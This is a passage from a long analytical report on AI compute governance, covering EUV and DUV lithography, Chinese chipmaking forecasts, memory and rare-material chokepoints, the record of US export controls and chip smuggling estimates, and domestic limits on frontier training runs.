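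Chip design software is harder to replace. Most of it comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from German-owned Siemens EDA, and in 2025 the US government briefly stopped all three from selling it to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that in March 2026 several leading figures in the Chinese chip industry, including the head of the design-software company Empyrean, called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak". Unlike a lithography machine, though, software can be copied without permission.

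### How an EUV machine works

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a pattern it can print. For a pattern of evenly spaced lines, the narrowest possible line is roughly

0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. This is called immersion. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and most EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33.

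- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

A fab can get finer lines out of a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, a technique called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the ones before it, so the fab makes fewer wafers and a smaller share of its chips work. That share is the yield. (Labels such as "7 nm" are names for generations of chips and no longer measure any part of them.)

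To make EUV light, the machine shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma hot enough to give off light at 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors in place of lenses. Each mirror carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, a few nanometres thick, and reflects about 70% of the light. The light bounces about eleven times on its way to the wafer, including once off the mask, which is also a mirror:

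0.7^11 ≈ 0.02

Only 2% of the light reaches the wafer, which is about 12 watts from ASML's production sources of roughly 600 watts. With a 15-watt source, each exposure would take 40 times as long. The mask and the wafer sweep past the light in opposite directions, and the machine has to keep them aligned to within a few nanometres while it prints well over a hundred wafers an hour.

Physicists have published the basic method of EUV lithography, but it is hard to make all of it work together reliably in a fab. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The most important suppliers are closed to a newcomer. Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013. ASML shipped its first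 demonstration machines in 2006, but no fab used EUV for commercial production until 2019. ASML could afford to keep going partly because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon already knew how to build lithography machines but never managed to make a commercial EUV machine.

### What China can build

China has begun making its own immersion DUV machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that took over engineering teams from two older Chinese lithography firms. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML supplies in a typical year.

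The first lithography machines were due to go to the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. The design is comparable to a machine ASML released in 2008, but nobody has published the new machine's speed or accuracy. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts come from Japan, and that late deliveries limited 2026 output to about five machines. A country that has to import parts for its own lithography machines is still vulnerable to export controls.

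China currently makes its advanced chips with ASML machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes the country's 7 nm chips to DUV machines stockpiled before the restrictions. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and at 20 a year Aishengna would need nine years to match that. The imported machines need regular maintenance, so foreign governments can restrict servicing as well as sales. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban both at five Chinese companies and press the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring outside engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

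Chinese companies have done much better with other chipmaking equipment. Domestic suppliers won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment spending in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% for machines that etch patterns and deposit thin films, but it was only 18% in lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies. This rule removes one of the main obstacles to better domestic machines. Fabs preferred ASML's, so local engineers had little chance to learn from production. A Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

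China's EUV machine is much further from production. A government project in Shenzhen, coordinated by Huawei and involving more than 3,000 researchers, completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but has not yet exposed a wafer. The engineers built it partly from second-hand ASML parts, and people in the project said building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was working on EUV but gave no date, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

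The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex displayed a 15-watt EUV light source, a fortieth as powerful as ASML's (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Its staff said 90% of the parts were Chinese and volume production was three to five years away, according to the Shanghai outlet 上观新闻 (*上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%*). A team in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by another method. Even if Langdao Silex keeps to its schedule, its light source will be ready between 2029 and 2031, and someone will still have to combine it with mirrors, moving stages and light-sensitive coatings.

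Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of EUV progress are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes him as saying that China publicised a simpler DUV machine years ago and that there has been no word since of a factory using it in mass production.

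### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

Predictions differ by more than a decade, mostly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

| Source of the estimate | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project | First working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 (official target 2028) |
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | All-Chinese DUV machines, pre-commercial EUV machines | 2030 |
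| UBS | Immersion DUV machines in high volume | 2028 to 2031 |
| AI Futures Project | DUV machines making 7 nm chips on a large commercial scale | 2032 to 2038 |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Not within a decade |
| AI Futures Project | EUV machines making 5 nm chips on a large commercial scale | 2037 to 2044 |

Many years can pass between a first working chip and a commercial machine. ASML had what could be called pre-commercial machines for 13 years before fabs used them in production, so the dates around 2030 are compatible with those around 2040.

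The AI Futures Project gets its dates by assuming that China will take as long as ASML did. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, and TSMC started making 5 nm chips with it in 2020, which is 23 years. China's effort began either in 2015, when the government made EUV a national goal, or around 2021, when Huawei took a central role:

- 2015 + 23 = 2038
- 2021 + 23 = 2044

The other calculation treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips. Counting from 2025, the same interval would put comparable Chinese chips in 2037 to 2039. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts compared patents and found Chinese light sources and lasers about as mature as ASML's were 15 years before it mass-produced EUV machines. At the same pace, China would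 mass-produce its own in about 2041.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China could go faster than ASML did. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that mistake and others like it. They can take apart the ASML machines they own, hire ASML's staff and steal its secrets. Hackers from China have broken into the company several times. The Chinese government's chipmaking fund also targets lithography. AI could take over much of the programming and simulation, though engineers would still have to test materials and machines physically.

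China also faces disadvantages that ASML didn't. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already among the best in the world when ASML began work on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories. Chinese companies make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that the country's fabs need even for DUV. One missing material can delay the whole machine, so a breakthrough in light sources would not by itself speed China up much. Machines in daily use at SMIC would be much better evidence of progress than another prototype.

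### Fabs and Huawei's chips

Besides buying good machines, TSMC has spent years adjusting hundreds of manufacturing steps until most of the chips on a wafer work. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines but still make few AI chips for other companies. TSMC's newer fabs in Arizona put part of its output directly under American jurisdiction.

SMIC is China's nearest equivalent to TSMC. TSMC began producing 7 nm chips in 2018 and is now at 2 nm, while 7 nm is still the most advanced generation that SMIC can make with acceptable yields. SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nm by multipatterning, but too many of the chips fail. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, and SMIC's was $8 billion in 2024.

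SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's data centre figures give some idea of their efficiency. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing power, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2 in Memphis. A Chinese developer using Huawei's chips therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same training run. China can tolerate this because it can build power stations quickly. SMIC's limited capacity is a harder problem, because less efficient chips also use up more of it for each unit of compute.

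Huawei doesn't publish its output or yields. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the figure is now out of date. More recent evidence from prices shows that buyers are short of alternatives. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that in September Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier. By Huawei's own specifications, the chip is about half as fast as an H100, which cost less than $37,000 when it came out in 2022.

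### Memory and packaging

The price rise came from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which may now limit Huawei more than the supply of processors does. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold more than 90% of the DRAM market, according to the consultancy Sinolytics, and they make nearly all HBM. The technology site Wccftech reports that Huawei has been drawing on a stockpile of Samsung memory from before the export controls.

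The leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, seemed close to replacing these suppliers in late 2025. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reports that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, and planned large-scale production in 2026. Analysts put it three to four years behind the leaders. By January 2026, technical problems and a requirement to use Chinese equipment had delayed mass production, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reports that in November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. By then Huawei was shipping memory under its own name, without disclosing where it came from.

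*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, to supply the HBM themselves. Huawei's researchers plan to present a memory design in February with connections twice as wide as those of HBM4, the newest standard. If it worked in mass production, Huawei could build fast memory from less advanced parts, but presenting a design at a conference is far from manufacturing it. CXMT, by contrast, has produced working samples, so memory will probably stop being the tightest limit years before lithography does.

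Advanced packaging is a weaker chokepoint. The connections between a processor and its memory are far wider than the wiring inside a chip, so packaging plants can use older lithography machines, which are almost the only kind Chinese companies sell in any number. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States also compete with TSMC in packaging. A cutoff would still hurt for a few years, because a newcomer has to learn to join large, expensive parts without breaking them. Tom's Hardware has warned that assembly could hold back Chinese HBM even once CXMT makes good memory chips.

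### Whether AI depends on rare materials

Chips consist mostly of silicon, one of the most common elements on Earth, so in one sense the sceptics are right that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. But fabs also need small amounts of materials that come from very few places, and China controls several of them.

China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and more than half of its germanium. Manufacturers use these metals in products including power electronics and the optical links between servers. In December 2024 China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control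 on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. Because the extension is short, China can still threaten to restore the suspended ban in the next round of trade talks.

A long Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would raise costs and delay some equipment, but other countries could replace the supply within several years. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and germanium comes mainly from refining zinc. Many countries have such refineries but stopped extracting the two metals because China sold them so cheaply.

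Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give China more leverage. Chipmaking machines use them in the magnets of their precision motors and in their lasers and optical parts. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade goods containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, with extra scrutiny for advanced chips. It suspended the rule a month later in a truce with the United States. A full cutoff would first hurt the companies that build new chipmaking machines. Fabs could keep running their existing machines until spare parts ran out.

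High-purity quartz is mainly an American chokepoint. Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles to grow the crystals for wafers, and most quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane closed the mines in September 2024. They reopened within weeks, before stocks ran low, so nobody knows how well wafer makers would cope without them for a year. Synthetic quartz exists but is much more expensive.

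Helium supplies have been disrupted more severely. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does this at a reasonable cost. The war between Iran, Israel and the United States closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and cut off supplies from Qatar, which produces about 30% of the world's helium. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatari infrastructure. Russia restricted its helium exports in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China banned its own exports in July.

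Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88% of its imported helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Yet by July, customs data showed that the United States had become the leading helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock, but one American chipmaker reported that a supplier was rationing deliveries. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, said she hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*).

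The chip industry lost nearly a third of the world's supply of helium, a gas it can't replace, and kept working because the United States had more to sell. A fab with no helium would have to stop, but causing that would require blocking American exports as well. The United States is the world's largest helium producer, although it sold its national reserve in 2024.

Helium and quartz are the materials whose loss is most likely to halt a fab, and the United States is the main source of both. Losing the materials China supplies, such as rare earths, would take longer to affect fabs and would mostly delay new equipment. China can still use the threat of cutting them off in bargaining, because American companies start to complain long before any fab stops. A treaty that included China would remove this threat, but a coalition that tried to stop AI development against China's will would have to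 stockpile rare earths first.

### How long the chokepoint is likely to last

Governments can no longer keep China from making any AI chips, but the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can still keep it from making very large numbers of them, mainly by refusing to sell or service immersion DUV machines. If UBS is right, that control will start to weaken between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project's dates of 2032 to 2038 are a better guide to when Chinese machines could support a large output of 7 nm chips, because a fab needs several years to get good yields from a new machine. TNW points out that Europe will probably lose its control over DUV well before China can match the EUV machines.

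China would need its own EUV machines to match TSMC's best chips, and most careful estimates put that in the late 2030s or early 2040s. These dates assume that engineers will work at roughly the speed they did in the 2000s. AI already does a good deal of programming and design work, and if it cut the 23 years ASML took by a third, a Chinese effort that began in 2021 would finish around 2036. China would then be able to make 5 nm chips, which TSMC has sold since 2020, and ASML would have had another decade to improve its machines.

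Christophe Fouquet, who runs ASML, has warned that tighter export rules would make China develop its own chipmaking machines faster, according to Global Times. ASML would lose sales under such rules, but the warning is plausible for DUV machines, because Chinese engineers are close enough to building their own that extra money and guaranteed customers would help. It is less convincing for EUV machines, which China has been unable to buy legally since 2019 and already treats as a national priority to develop.

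The chokepoint would be stronger for a coalition that included China. A country outside it would have to start without SMIC's experience or China's 180 imported machines, and nobody else is trying to rebuild the whole chain. Such a coalition could probably prevent the rest of the world from making advanced AI chips until at least the 2040s, as long as its members continued to agree.

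## What export controls on AI chips have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has used its hold over the chip supply chain to keep the best AI chips out of China. No government had tried to deny a rival compute on such a scale before, so the results are the best available evidence of how well denying compute works. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department office that writes the rules, described the goal as holding back China's military modernisation and surveillance without damaging America's lead in technology. The controls were never meant to end Chinese AI development.

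### How a chip comes under control

American rules give each chip a score for "total processing performance". The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 manages about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its score is the same either way:

2,000 × 8 = 1,000 × 16 = 16,000

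The first rule, of October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau will almost always refuse the licence, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because every advanced fab uses some American technology or equipment. A trader in Malaysia therefore needs an American licence to send an H100 on to Shanghai. But American officials can't search a Malaysian warehouse without Malaysia's help, and smugglers have taken advantage of that.

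### Four years of changing rules

Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts. The H800 computed as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the condition on data exchange, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also required licences for sales to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, even if the buyer was in another country.

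Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400, about 15% of the H100's score. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a great deal in running trained models. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The Trump administration let sales resume that summer in return for 15% of the proceeds, but China then restricted the imports.

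In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. A year later it had not issued one, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress first. The Diffusion Rule had also moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it did, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

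Washington loosened its central restriction on chip sales to China on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its Blackwell chips don't. A seller may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and must certify that the exports won't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The government also takes 25% of the proceeds, which gives it a financial interest in sales it is supposed to restrict.

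The controls have rarely been a complete ban. For most of the time since 2022, Nvidia has had at least one AI chip it could legally sell to China.

### How many chips got through

In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its larger systems weighs nearly two tonnes. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

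Almost everyone now agrees that smuggling happens, but the cases with firm evidence are small. A plea deal with the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers, worth about $13 million, declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

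The largest cases are still allegations. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. They allege that employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the buyer was a firm in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

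Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, so the audit is weak evidence of smuggling.

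The Megaspeed case shows how long enforcement can take. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts sales to named firms, until 23 November 2026.

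### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege diversions worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody detected. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last step. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China:

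- If investigators detect 80% of smuggling, the total is about 190,000.
- If they detect 25%, it is 600,000.
- If they detect 10%, it is 1.5 million.

Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible and uses 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion. Smugglers can be hard to catch. Gregory Allen told a US House committee that some had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection.

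The second method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the amount each one sells. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank whose approach Epoch AI adapted, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate.

Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. That estimate and part of Epoch AI's both started from the CNAS figures, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

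SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a higher figure. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, say the firm's records of chip production and destinations show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. This leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The number of H100-equivalents in 1.5 gigawatts depends on how efficient the chips are:

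- At the power draw of an H100 server given earlier, 1.5 gigawatts runs about 1.2 million.
- At the world average, it runs up to 2.3 million, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the needs of 15 million at over 10 gigawatts.

Outsiders can't check the firm's private data, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites public trade statistics as support. China's reported imports of Taiwanese servers are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. According to the paper, China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The mismatch alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that export controls don't cover.

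Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. These shipments are unlikely to be licensed sales, since the January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. SemiAnalysis values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI counts $2.5 billion worth of servers as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, although some of the money must have gone to ordinary servers.

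That would make smuggling in 2026 almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all earlier years combined. Adding the two gives about 1.3 million, near the bottom of the range for 1.5 gigawatts, so the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures may both be roughly right for different dates. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a similar but smaller gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

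### What the leaks were worth

Known smuggling allegations cover 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself by the end of 2025. That implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes just over three months to go from 1.2 to 1.9 million. Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggling give about two months and six months. Smuggled chips therefore probably put Chinese developers a few months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, but they did not close the gap with the United States.

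Smuggling on the same scale would be disastrous for a ban on frontier training. The smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's stock, but 660,000 H100-equivalents working together at the speed assumed earlier could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four and a half days. A coalition enforcing the ban would have to find the chips after they arrived.

Fewer chips would probably be smuggled under a treaty that China had joined than under export controls. Selling smuggled American chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers can advertise them online and buyers can sign contracts for them. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, China would have to register those chips, and the police could shut the dealers down.

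### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. At the end of 2025, China as a whole had only slightly more compute than OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

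The gap in quality between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. In November 2026 a group of senators cited estimates that China's best models were six to nine months behind America's. At the growth rate used above, a sevenfold gap in compute would correspond to about fourteen months. The gap in models is smaller partly because American companies divide their compute between several rival developers and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, and have become good at getting more out of each chip.

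Several Chinese developers have complained about chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research on its next models. Developers that are behind have a reason to blame their hardware, but the prices Chinese companies pay also suggest a shortage. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

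Huawei's chips give these developers an imperfect substitute for Western ones, partly because of the software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

The evidence indicates that export controls have delayed individual Chinese developers. The length of the delay is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe a China that had free access to chips. Some of the gap with American developers would exist even without the controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so some of them could not have bought American quantities of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance probably could have. American rules also changed too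 often for a clean comparison of the years before and after a ban, and the chips that Chinese firms bought legally before each change stayed useful for years.

A large part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice, because it held back chips that Washington was willing to sell. EconoTimes reports that the US approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, yet Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong alone nearly match Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025.

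### Whether the controls strengthened China's chip industry

Supporters of the controls blame weak enforcement for the controls' failures. McGuire (2025), who worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among America's most powerful tools in its technological competition with China. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimates that the United States will have about six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027 under current conditions, and would have twelve times as much if it stopped smuggling, controlled remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Doubling the ratio equals about five months of growth at the usual rate. The higher forecast assumes that much tougher enforcement would succeed, which no government has yet shown. The first serious attempt to limit remote access began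 only in November 2026.

Critics answer that the controls have given China a reason to replace American suppliers. Whitney (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, found that the controls had sped up and expanded Chinese firms' efforts to design American technology out of their products. This is good evidence that the firms tried harder, but it doesn't show how many more chips they made.

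China's effort to make its own chips also began well before the bans on AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) dates its national semiconductor policy to 2014. China's limits on H200 imports suggest that Beijing wants domestic chips even when it can buy American ones. Huang could reply that China learned from earlier bans not to depend on American suppliers. That is plausible, but if so, selling it more chips now would not reverse that.

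A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory have so far kept Huawei from making enough chips to supply them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

That could change as China's factories improve. Rhodium Group has modelled how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

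| American policy | Slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | Fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and remote access | 17 times | 5 times |

The critics could be right about 2030 only if strict controls caused the fast growth and open access prevented it. Even then, on these estimates, the United States would have five times as much compute as China under either policy. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave China further behind whether that growth is fast or slow. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 2030, because if China had built a large chip industry under strict controls, it would no longer need American chips, and the United States would have little left to withhold.

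## Stopping development in one country, and whether it moves to another

Export controls restrict developers in other countries. A government that wants less frontier training can also restrict its own developers, using its courts, inspectors and partial control over their electricity. But developers elsewhere will carry on, and the companies it stops may try to move abroad.

### What a government can do at home

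A government could require a licence for every large training run. Belfield describes how such a system could grow out of the reporting rules that the United States had in 2024. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run and later submit a risk assessment, much as the builder of a nuclear power station has to argue that it is safe. Eventually a regulator would have to approve each run in advance, as happens with rocket launches. This would affect only the five to ten companies that can afford frontier training, and each of them does it only once or twice a year. A government that wanted to stop frontier training could use the same system to refuse every application.

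American presidents also have emergency powers, though Congress wrote them for other purposes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private companies' output towards national defence. The Biden administration based its reporting rules on it, but requiring reports is much milder than closing a company's main business. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A president who halted private AI training by decree would probably face the same objection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is better suited to stopping a company from leaving, because it lets the president block dealings with foreign countries and firms after declaring an emergency.

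State and local governments control most building permits and influence connections to the power grid. They have already used these powers against data centres, mainly because residents worry about electricity bills and water.

### What the data-centre moratoria stopped

American local governments have passed more than 300 bans and moratoria on data centres since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). But SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one in October and found that the moratoria would probably delay only three, as Tom's Hardware reports in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with a moratorium, and 38 gigawatts of new data centres are expected nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria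 did not cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or came too late. For instance, a ban on new applications does not affect a project that already has its permits.

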